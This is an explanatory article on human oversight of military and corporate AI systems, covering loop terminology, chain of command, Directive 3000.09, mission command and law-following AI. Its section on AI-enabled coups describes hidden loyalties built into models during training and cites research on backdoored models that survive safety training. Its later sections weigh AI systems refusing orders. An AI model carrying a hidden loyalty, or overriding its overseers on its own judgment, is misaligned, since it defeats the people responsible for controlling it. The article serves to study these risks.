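# Human oversight, chain of command and ownership of AI systems in armies and companies

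## What do "human in the loop", "chain of command" and "owner" mean?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people direct it, watch what it does and can correct or stop it. Armies have faced the problem of oversight since the 1970s, when the first highly automated air-defence weapons appeared. Companies have faced it more recently, as they let AI systems buy goods, answer customers and write software. In both armies and companies, one system may now handle work that used to pass through several ranks of people.

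How much oversight such a system needs depends partly on what it is allowed to do. A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises, and formally leaves the decision to a person. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) cites press reports about one example, Habsora ("the Gospel"), an Israeli system that recommends bombing targets to human analysts. A system in charge starts actions itself, or directs people or other systems.

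### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts with nobody in place to approve or stop it.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the Pentagon's labels for weapons to the loop terms. "Semi-autonomous" weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons have one on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have none. The match is a little loose, because semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked, so that person gives approval once, before launch.

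Armies reportedly use the Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril, with a human in the loop, meaning that the operator decides whether to attack when the drone finds a possible target. The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence weapon, has a human on the loop when its crew runs it in automatic mode. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars, has nobody in or on the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, is a less certain example. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job unaided, though the V2U has come closest.

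The same weapon can have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on how people operate it. Anduril markets the Altius as having an operator on the loop because the drone can fly the entire mission by itself; a human is in the loop only because its users choose to keep one there. The Patriot can be switched between a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if the operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator halts it.

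*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system on and off for more than 35 years, shows how much such a setting can matter. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet. Commanders then left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would have to take a second look before anything fired. Later the system displayed an incoming missile that did not exist, and the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F-18. Standby had in effect put a human back in the loop, and the director either did not know or did not remember that his order would undo that.

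Speed is the usual reason for running a weapon this way. Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. Purchasing software can work in a similar way. A program may place a 500-dollar order by itself but hold a 50,000-dollar order until a manager signs, so it has a human on the loop for small orders and in the loop for large ones.

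Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for approval purposes. So a weapon can be classified as autonomous and still have a human in the loop when its crew uses it in semi-autonomous mode.

### What the loop leaves out

The phrase "human in the loop" goes back at least to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli accepts that the phrase suits simple, linear systems, in which one isolated decision follows from defined inputs, but he wants the Pentagon to stop using it for anything more complex.

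His first complaint is that people disagree about where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the armed, uncrewed "loyal wingman" that the US Air Force is developing. A pilot in another aircraft "calls plays" and the drone carries them out, though it might break off to respond to a sudden threat. Some would say that pilot is on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

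The image of a loop also sets no standard for how well the human does the job. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. A human certifies the target, but has so little time that the certification may amount to pressing a button on cue. DiNapoli argues that a person half asleep at the switch is as much "in the loop" as an alert one. He cites nine roles that people play in a loop, as listed by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. These include correcting errors, absorbing blame and preserving a human job. A rule that requires only a human in the loop is easy to meet, because a person in any of these roles would satisfy it.

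The loop also leaves out people whose work came earlier, such as a system's developers. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to press reporting that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system faced known consequences.

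DiNapoli's remaining objection is that talk of loops defines people by their position around a machine, when the machine ought to be subordinate to them. He would rather speak of hybrid human-machine systems, in which many people and programs contribute to an outcome. His test for human control is whether a person can understand and shape that outcome.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The cruise-control puzzle mostly disappears once the speaker names the action. For the decision to fire, a Patriot in semi-automatic mode has a human in the loop and a Patriot in automatic mode has a human on the loop, and no rival terms describe this difference more exactly. But naming the action doesn't show whether the person is only rubber-stamping it, or account for the designers and senior officers whose choices came before it. DiNapoli's own test also has a weakness, because a person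 could pass it by setting the system up well, with no means of stopping it afterwards. Three of the four earlier definitions of "meaningful human control" that he compares require that a person be able to intervene, but he drops this requirement as too narrow and out of step with what states already do.

Lawmakers still use the phrase "human in the loop". Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for every intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. The bill lists these as alternatives, so a person who only watches might be enough. It exempts missile defence, where a human has the least time to think.

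### The chain of command

One person may operate an AI system, but others chose it, set its limits and gave that person the job. Armies call this line of people the chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which orders US security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping commanders accountable for it, formally defines the chain as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective.

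"Designated" means that the chain is set up before anything goes wrong. "Individuals" means people, so on a plain reading an AI system cannot be a link in the chain, whatever work it does. The definition covers only what passes down the chain. In ordinary use, the term also includes accountability upward, so the operator answers to the commander, and the commander to someone higher, for what happened below them.

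The person who approves an action does not have to be the one at the controls. The Pentagon's directive distinguishes between people who authorise the use of a weapon, direct its use and operate it. After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only with specific permission from the Air Force's controlling authority. The human in the loop was now several levels up and in another service, often too far away to answer in time when the target was a ballistic missile.

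An AI system in charge fits badly into a chain of command, where only people can hold authority. A CSIS paper describes a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine as the work of three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. The paper forecasts that software coordinating many drones will take over much of this work, and will soon choose what to strike and when. CSIS also wants the United States to build such software quickly. If the forecast is right, the software will be passing orders down the chain without holding any authority itself.

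Companies also have a chain of command, though they seldom call it that. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive. The chief executive delegates to managers, who delegate to the supervisors of daily work. Each level receives authority through budgets and signing limits, and answers to the level above through reports and audits. But an employee who refuses an instruction usually risks only their job, whereas a soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits an offence. Neither an army nor a company can give orders to the firm that supplies its software, so it can only hold that firm to a contract.

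### The roles behind "owner"

We can know who may give a system orders without knowing who owns it. People use the word "owner" for several distinct roles, which different parties often hold.

- **The holder of legal title** has property rights in the thing itself. For a missile launcher this is simple. With software, title commonly stays with the maker and the customer gets a licence.
- **The supplier** builds or hosts the AI model on which the system runs.
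- **The deployer** is the organisation or person that configures the system and puts it to work. Some papers call this party the operator.
- **The account holder** is the party in whose name the account with the supplier stands. It may be the deployer, but it may also be a contractor, a subsidiary or one employee with a company credit card.
- **The operator**, in the plain sense, is the individual at the controls who supervises the system while it runs.

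For oversight, the most useful meaning of "owner" is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system runs and who has the right to stop it. Others may be able to stop the system without holding that right themselves. An operator can press the stop button, but does so on the owner's authority. A supplier may be able to cut off the model, whether or not its contract permits that, which is why the White House wants no company to be able to disable a military AI system. CSIS makes a similar distinction when it argues that the US military should own its coordinating software and leave private firms to develop it.

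### Two invented cases

Two invented cases show how the roles and the ranks fit together. In reality, the Pentagon was not publicly known in March 2026 to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The first is an air-defence battery. It has a radar, a control station and several launchers, like the real Patriot battery described in CSIS's *Patriot*. An AI system classifies what the radar picks up, selects hostile tracks and starts engagements. The operator watches a screen and has a few seconds to halt a shot. The battery commander chooses whether the system runs in this automatic mode or waits for approval. A theatre commander, who runs the war in the whole region, decides what the batteries may shoot at and when they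 may use automatic mode. The minister of defence approved the purchase of the system and answers for it to parliament.

The second is an AI agent that handles purchasing at a manufacturer. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out several steps of a task without a person approving each one. This one works out which parts the factory will need, picks vendors and places orders. It also directs other agents, which collect quotes, chase late deliveries and book freight. A supervisor follows the orders on a screen and can cancel them. The head of purchasing sets the sum above which the system must wait for a signature. The chief executive decided to hand purchasing over to the system, and the board oversees the chief executive.

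In each case the model runs on the computers of an outside supplier, which can update it or switch it off.

| Role | Air-defence battery | Purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The state, for the radar and launchers; the supplier, for the model | The manufacturer, for its own computers and data; the supplier, for the model |
| Supplier | The AI company that hosts the model | The AI company that hosts the model |
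| Deployer | The army | The manufacturer |
| Account holder | The defence ministry's procurement office | The consultancy that set the system up |
| Operator | The soldier at the console | The supervisor |
| Owner | The state | The manufacturer |

Both systems normally run with a human on the loop. The soldier has seconds to step in, and a wrong shot can kill an aircrew. The supervisor usually has hours to cancel an order, but has to follow hundreds of them, some made by agents that no person instructed. If either system does harm and nobody above it in the chain of command seems to meet the conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

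## Why should humans oversee a system at every level of command?

In the invented air-defence battery, the soldier at the console has a few seconds to halt a shot. By then the minister, the theatre commander, the battery commander and the supplier's engineers have already made most of the decisions that determine whether the shot is right or wrong. The engineers chose the radar recordings from which the model learned to tell an airliner from a bomber.

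Suppose those recordings included very few airliners in a steep descent, and the system marks one as hostile on the soldier's screen. He can halt the shot if other information, such as a flight plan or a call from air traffic control, contradicts the marking. But neither he nor the soldiers at other batteries that run the same model can see the gap in the recordings.

The basic reason for human oversight along the whole chain of command is that decisions at several levels determine the outcome. A person at the last step can correct only the mistakes that become visible there in time.

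| Decision | Who makes it for the battery | Who makes it for the purchasing system | What the operator can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system may do | The minister | The chief executive | Report it upward |
| Where it may act | The theatre commander | The head of purchasing, who picks the markets | Halt a single action that looks out of place |
| Against what, or with whom | The theatre commander, who lists the target types | The head of purchasing, who sets the standards for vendors | Halt an action if the screen shows the wrong classification |
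| With which data | The supplier's engineers and the army's testers | The consultancy that connected the price and stock records | Very little, because the screen shows only results |
| When it must stop and ask | The battery commander, who chooses the mode | The head of purchasing, who sets the spending limit | Stop the system, if there is time |

Some mistakes never appear on the operator's screen. The supervisor at the manufacturer can cancel an order that looks too large, but she won't notice that the system failed to place an order it should have, or that it dropped a better vendor before drawing up the list.

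People higher up also lack some information. A theatre commander may know the rules for the whole region but not that an aircraft radioed a distress call two minutes ago. This is a reason to have different checks at different levels. Five officers who look at the same symbol on the same screen mostly add delay, and each may assume that another has looked properly. To be useful, an overseer at any level needs to see what people decided there and have the authority to change it.

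### When the system interprets the order

With older military software, people interpreted the orders. Programmers wrote down in advance what should trigger an alert, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter, and the system applied the rule. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) examines what changes when the software is an AI agent built on a large language model, which can take instructions in ordinary language. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic focuses mostly on an early step called data fusion, which combines reports from drones, radars, patrols and intercepted calls into one picture.

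In one of her examples, a commander says in the middle of an operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. Nobody programmed the system to look for hostages, but it searches all available sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and identifies the most likely truck.

The same abilities that make such an agent useful also take decisions away from people. An older system would stop and consult someone whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level. An agent may recall that tree shade changed the apparent colour of this type of vehicle last time, and carry on without asking even though its confidence is lower than usual. Programmers can still write a fixed rule for when to ask a human, but if a language model applies the rule, the model also decides how to interpret it.

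An agent also breaks an order into smaller goals. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might plan surveillance, identification and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. The commander approved the order but not those priorities. And because the agent keeps a memory of earlier events, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

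The purchasing agent could drift in the same way. If it is told to keep the factory running at the lowest cost, it might start to weigh a vendor's late delivery in March more heavily than a missing safety certificate. Nobody in the company would have told it to, yet this ranking would affect every quote the supervisor sees.

Davidovic argues that human judgment counts only if it is part of the explanation of why a force struck this target and not that one. Signing off on a target that an agent selected doesn't meet this standard. Davidovic compares this to a case in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the main explanation for the error is the officer's choice of evidence.

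She also doubts that people could monitor the agent as it works. There is too much data for a person to follow, so they would need another AI tool, which would interpret some of the data itself. They would then be checking whether that tool works rather than judging targets.

Davidovic's argument is philosophical, and she tests no system. She takes Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, as her model, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows a language-model agent at its centre. There is clearer evidence that armies want such agents. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which she quotes, the Pentagon promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

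The prosecutor comparison is also weaker than it seems. Human analysts have always chosen what a commander sees, and few people conclude that commanders exercise no judgment. But a commander can question an analyst, and an inquiry can ask the analyst why evidence was missing. The comparison is therefore a good reason to put a person in charge of the data stage, with the power to inspect what the agent discarded. Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She wants better testing, some safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. Where people can't exercise real judgment, she would rather armies stop relying on it, because a nominal sign-off distracts from other ways of reducing the danger.

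### Moving control to the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that armies might do better to put their effort into oversight before the moment of decision. He considers a last-moment override the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short, information is poor and the operator is under stress. Most people assume instead that the higher the stakes, the more we need a human at the moment of decision.

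In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers now see a white van that may carry explosives or groceries. Any rule for acting on such a weak signal will miss some real threats and harm some innocent people, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

In an invented example, ten of 1,000 white vans carry explosives. A sensitive setting flags nine of the ten, along with 99 harmless vans. A stricter setting flags six of the ten and only ten harmless vans. The stricter setting spares 89 innocent drivers but lets three more bombs through. An operator who judges one van at a time can't see this trade-off, and operators in different places would make it differently. Santoro wants commanders and lawmakers to settle it beforehand through doctrine and rules of engagement, which engineers then build into the system.

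One objection is that combat is too varied for any model to have learned it. Santoro replies that a tired person with a few seconds to think will probably also misjudge a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data. This reply is strong when the operator has only the same information as the system, but weaker when the operator has another source, such as the distress call from the airliner. It also matters less in most companies, where the supervisor has hours to think and can often reverse a mistake. Santoro accepts that human oversight can work as a backstop in such settings.

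The F-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 gives his view some support, because the officer who gave the fatal order misjudged what his own launchers would do. But commanders in the field had chosen the launchers' settings, so people keep making design choices after a system leaves the factory.

Santoro would keep human operators on the front line to watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of engagements that drifts from what its designers expected, and to step in when they see one. Engineers, procurement officers and the leaders who authorised the system would also share responsibility, in different degrees. An engineer who followed protocols in good faith would be less responsible than one who ignored a known fault.

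So his proposal moves the judgment about individual targets up the chain of command and leaves another check below. The two depend on each other. If the enemy starts moving explosives in ambulances, the people who set the threshold may be the last to know. An operator who notices needs a way to reach them, and they need the authority to change it before the next ambulance arrives.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the same upward movement in five steps, from systems that only sort data to systems that direct themselves. As autonomy rises, human judgment shifts into design and policy, and people no longer deliberate at the moment of action. Slow procedures used to force people to pause, they add, and AI removes those pauses. In their view, the danger comes less from autonomy than from passive overseers and blurred responsibility. They would restore some of the pauses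 with compulsory human approval once a situation escalates past a set threshold, and would keep decision logs that others can audit. They offer no trial of this scheme, but it shows that human judgment in the design of a system can be combined with human approval during its use.

### Mission command for machines

Armies already have a way to control subordinates whom nobody can watch. Under mission command, which dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a commander sets an operation's purpose, desired outcome and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose commanding autonomous machines the same way. Constant supervision requires a continuous radio link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that armies wanted from autonomy.

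A fictional story illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded and enemy missiles keep helicopters away, so the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the one with moderate cover, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time.

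On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3%, so the vehicle makes the decision by itself. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as initiative that a good human subordinate would show. But no character in the story makes its most important decision, which is that the vehicle goes ahead instead of waiting when it can't reach the commander. Somebody must have decided that in advance. The rule is sensible for an ambulance, but in an armed vehicle it would mean that a broken radio link widens the machine's authority to use force, and an enemy could jam the link on purpose. Someone well above the platoon should therefore decide whether a vehicle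 may proceed when it gets no answer.

Mission command therefore redistributes oversight but does not replace it. Hepworth and colleagues list monitoring as one of mission command's four functions, alongside stating the intent, assigning roles and setting constraints. The vehicle in their story also went through months of training, evaluation and certification, so other people had to decide beforehand what it could safely interpret for itself. A company does something similar when it gives a purchasing agent a target and a spending limit. Someone still has to choose a suitable limit, and someone has to notice when it no longer fits.

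The analogy with human subordinates is imperfect, as Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge. They assess six principles of mission command and think all but mutual trust can apply to machines in some form. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust the commander. The six principles don't include refusal, even though an officer with enough judgment to interpret an order also has enough to recognise that it's unlawful.

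### Subordinates who refuse

On 16 March 1968, US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. A few refused when their lieutenant, William Calley, ordered them to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing from above, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers, and had the villagers flown to safety. He then reported what he had seen, and the commander of the operation ordered the company to stop.

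Most of the soldiers at My Lai either took part in the killing or did nothing, so refusals did not protect most of the victims. The killing stopped because a report went up the chain of command to someone willing to act on it.

Companies rely on the same check. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, found that the firm had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went over his head to the board's audit committee, and in June the company announced that it had misstated about 3.8 billion dollars. Lower-level accountants had made the false entries on instruction, some after objecting.

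A fully obedient AI system would have made those entries without objecting. If a system that took its instructions from Sullivan had also done the auditing, it would have stopped when he asked. Delay matters as well as open refusal. When reluctant people ask for written orders, consult a lawyer or work slowly, they give others time to find out what is going on.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers have to carry out the coup, officials run the government and workers keep the economy going, so any of these groups can stop a seizure of power by not cooperating. If AI systems could do all this work, a very small group might take over a country without persuading anyone.

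They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, which would remove the refusals. A small group could get exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else has weaker ones. Or somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust.

A system with a hidden loyalty behaves normally while it secretly serves a particular person. An executive at an AI company, a foreign spy or a rogue engineer might create this loyalty during training. An army could buy such a system, find in tests that it obeys the law, and deploy it widely, because the system would not act on its loyalty until the right moment. If AI systems also help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a language model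 trained to misbehave on a hidden cue could still do so after standard safety training.

Hidden loyalties are the hardest case for oversight along the chain of command. Everyone from the minister to the operator could do their job properly and see nothing wrong, because the loyalty was built into the system at the supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent auditors to examine the models, the training data and the code. They also want governments to buy military systems from several suppliers, and they want no single person to direct enough of those systems to stage a coup.

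Variety among soldiers makes it more likely that someone will refuse an unlawful order. If an unlawful plan needs 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them, each also with a 10% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all respond alike, so the chance that none refuses is close to 90%. Real soldiers' decisions are far from independent, as My Lai shows, but soldiers are seldom as alike as copies of one program.

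The coup argument is a forecast that depends on AI systems becoming able to replace most soldiers and officials. A plotter today would still need many people. The argument also depends on human reluctance being a strong check, although many coup leaders have found enough willing soldiers. Even so, a government could lose this check gradually as it automates one office after another for ordinary reasons of cost and speed.

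### Law-following AI

An AI system could perhaps refuse illegal orders itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order, and it would also avoid illegal means of carrying out a legal one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a precedent in the law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else keeps an independent duty to obey the law.

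An "AI henchman" cares about the law only as far as breaking it might get its principal into trouble, so it will break the law whenever the gain looks larger than the risk. An AI agent doesn't face the prison, lawsuits and disgrace that human officials personally face, so a government staffed by henchmen would lose one of the main restraints on its conduct.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the medicine that protects his eyesight. The prisoner goes partly blind. In the United States, he could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the statute wouldn't apply, because the agent isn't a "person". He couldn't successfully sue the medical staff either, because they acted on a false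 note, and in some states he couldn't sue the state itself, which would leave him with no remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that for government AI agents, prevention matters more than punishment afterwards. They would bar agents from certain posts unless somebody has demonstrated that the agents follow the law.

Language models can read statutes themselves, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Exams are a limited test, though, because they give students the facts, while an agent with an unlawful order may have only the facts that its superior chose to give it.

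Existing law also doesn't fully fit AI systems. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to establish for an AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts that are harmless when one person does them become harmful when very capable systems do them at great speed and scale. Designing a system to follow the law also doesn't help if someone has secretly trained it to stop doing so on cue, so the audits for hidden loyalties would still be necessary.

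### Who answers for a refusal?

A soldier who refuses an order can be imprisoned by a court martial if he is wrong about the law. A machine that refuses can't be punished, and the commander who gave the order has nobody to blame. Critics can fairly say that such a machine holds a veto for which nobody is accountable.

An AI system's refusal is more serious when people cannot act without the system. If an AI purchasing agent declines to place an order that it considers illegal, the head of purchasing can place it herself and take responsibility, so the agent has no more of a veto than one employee who refuses. But if an army's batteries can fire only through the AI system, its refusal leaves the army unable to fire them. Armies that want machines able to refuse therefore need to keep a way for people to act without them, which requires money and training.

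It also matters whose reading of the law an AI system applies. A system that relies on its own reasoning might reach conclusions that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, so that human judges keep the authority. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and it is uncertain whether Congress could require AI systems to disregard them.

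Relying on judges would create a new concentration of power, since one ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following system at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. They also doubt that machines should strictly obey every law. People break minor rules all the time, and legislators often write laws without expecting perfect enforcement.

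These proposals deal with who interprets the law, but somebody must still be responsible for each refusal. One way to arrange this is for the system to stop, record its reason and pass the order to a named person, who either upholds the refusal or overrules it in writing. That person is responsible for the outcome either way, and the people who approved the system's rules for refusing are responsible for those rules.

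The person with the power to overrule the system can't always be the next superior, because a superior who is planning a coup could use that power to further it. For the gravest orders, such as using force against a parliament, someone outside that line of command would have to hold the power. In a company, the board's audit committee could hold it. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at WorldCom, went to the company's audit committee when the finance chief asked her to delay her audit.

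A battery facing a ballistic missile has no time to refer decisions to a lawyer, and the crew could be killed if the machine paused to do so. People therefore have to settle the legal limits for such a weapon in advance. A coup takes many orders over hours or days, so pausing for a second opinion would do a lawful government much less harm.

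## What do military rules require of the people in command?

Armies set many of a weapon's limits in advance through written rules, which give each rank its own duties. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules, mainly Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023.

### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, and it sets out how officials approve such weapons. The directive does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. It also does not require someone to watch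 every autonomous weapon, because operator-supervised weapons are only one kind of autonomous weapon under the directive. When the current version came out, a Pentagon official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Breaking Defense reported.

The directive never defines "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for international talks in Geneva, the US government explained that the word is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. Some flexibility is needed, since a gun that shoots down mortar rounds leaves a soldier a few seconds at most to decide, while a staff may plan a strike on a bunker for a week. A rule strict enough for the bunker strike would make the gun useless. But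 the flexibility also makes it very hard for outsiders to show that a particular weapon fails to meet the standard.

The directive's definitions are more exact. If an operator picks out one column of enemy tanks and sends a group of missiles after it, the missiles count as semi-autonomous, even if software decides which missile hits which tank. If the operator instead tells them to destroy any tank of a certain model, they count as autonomous, because naming a general class of target doesn't count as selecting a target under the directive.

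A weapon must also complete its attack within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. For example, a commander who sends a drone to look for enemy radars in a valley for 40 minutes knows roughly who is there at launch. Her knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies and the further it strays. A relief convoy, for instance, may have driven in since the launch. The limits keep the weapon within the situation she assessed. However, the directive sets no maximum, so a commander who intends to search a whole province for a week could also comply with this particular rule.

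The controls have to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. A battalion director lacked this knowledge in 2003 when he brought his Patriot launchers to ready, which caused them to fire on an F-18.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding, when troops receive the weapon for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that the weapon has done well enough in tests under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, that engineers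 can quickly reprogram it if it acts in unintended ways, and that somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or its data. If the army later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, targets or setting, the weapon needs a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

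The invented air-defence battery would probably qualify for the defensive exemption while it guards a base against missiles. The exemption covers only "materiel" (equipment) targets, and the directive leaves open how this applies to crewed aircraft. This gap is awkward because Patriot batteries shot down crewed aircraft in 2003.

The directive has a larger gap for decision-support systems. It excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which on its face leaves out software that recommends targets. If an officer accepts a recommendation and sends a guided missile, the missile is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. The directive therefore requires no senior review of the software or the missile, even if the officer spent ten seconds on the choice. Other Pentagon policies still apply to both, but the rule best known for protecting human judgment doesn't cover the stage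 where Davidovic thinks people are losing that judgment.

Below the senior officials, the armed services must certify that operators have learned what a system can and can't do. Combatant commanders, the four-star officers who run operations in a region or a field such as space, must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. A regional commander who wanted to turn an exempt base-defence battery into a weapon that hunts aircraft over enemy territory would first need approval from the senior officials in Washington.

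The directive's review requires the holders of particular offices to check and approve a weapon at the design stage, where Santoro wants more of the judgment to be made. These officials all belong to the department that wants the weapon, which is a fair reason to doubt the review's independence. They also have to decide what level of safety is enough, because the directive requires only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its objectives.

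### How closely projects follow the principles

AI in weapons must also conform to five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 Pentagon memo added six tenets of "responsible AI", including department-wide oversight and real-time monitoring.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The systems' tasks include identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system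 continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were still at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least the first steps to follow the tenets. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a human on the loop is useful only if someone is assigned to watch. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The Pentagon division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten approved posts by February 2026.

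### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

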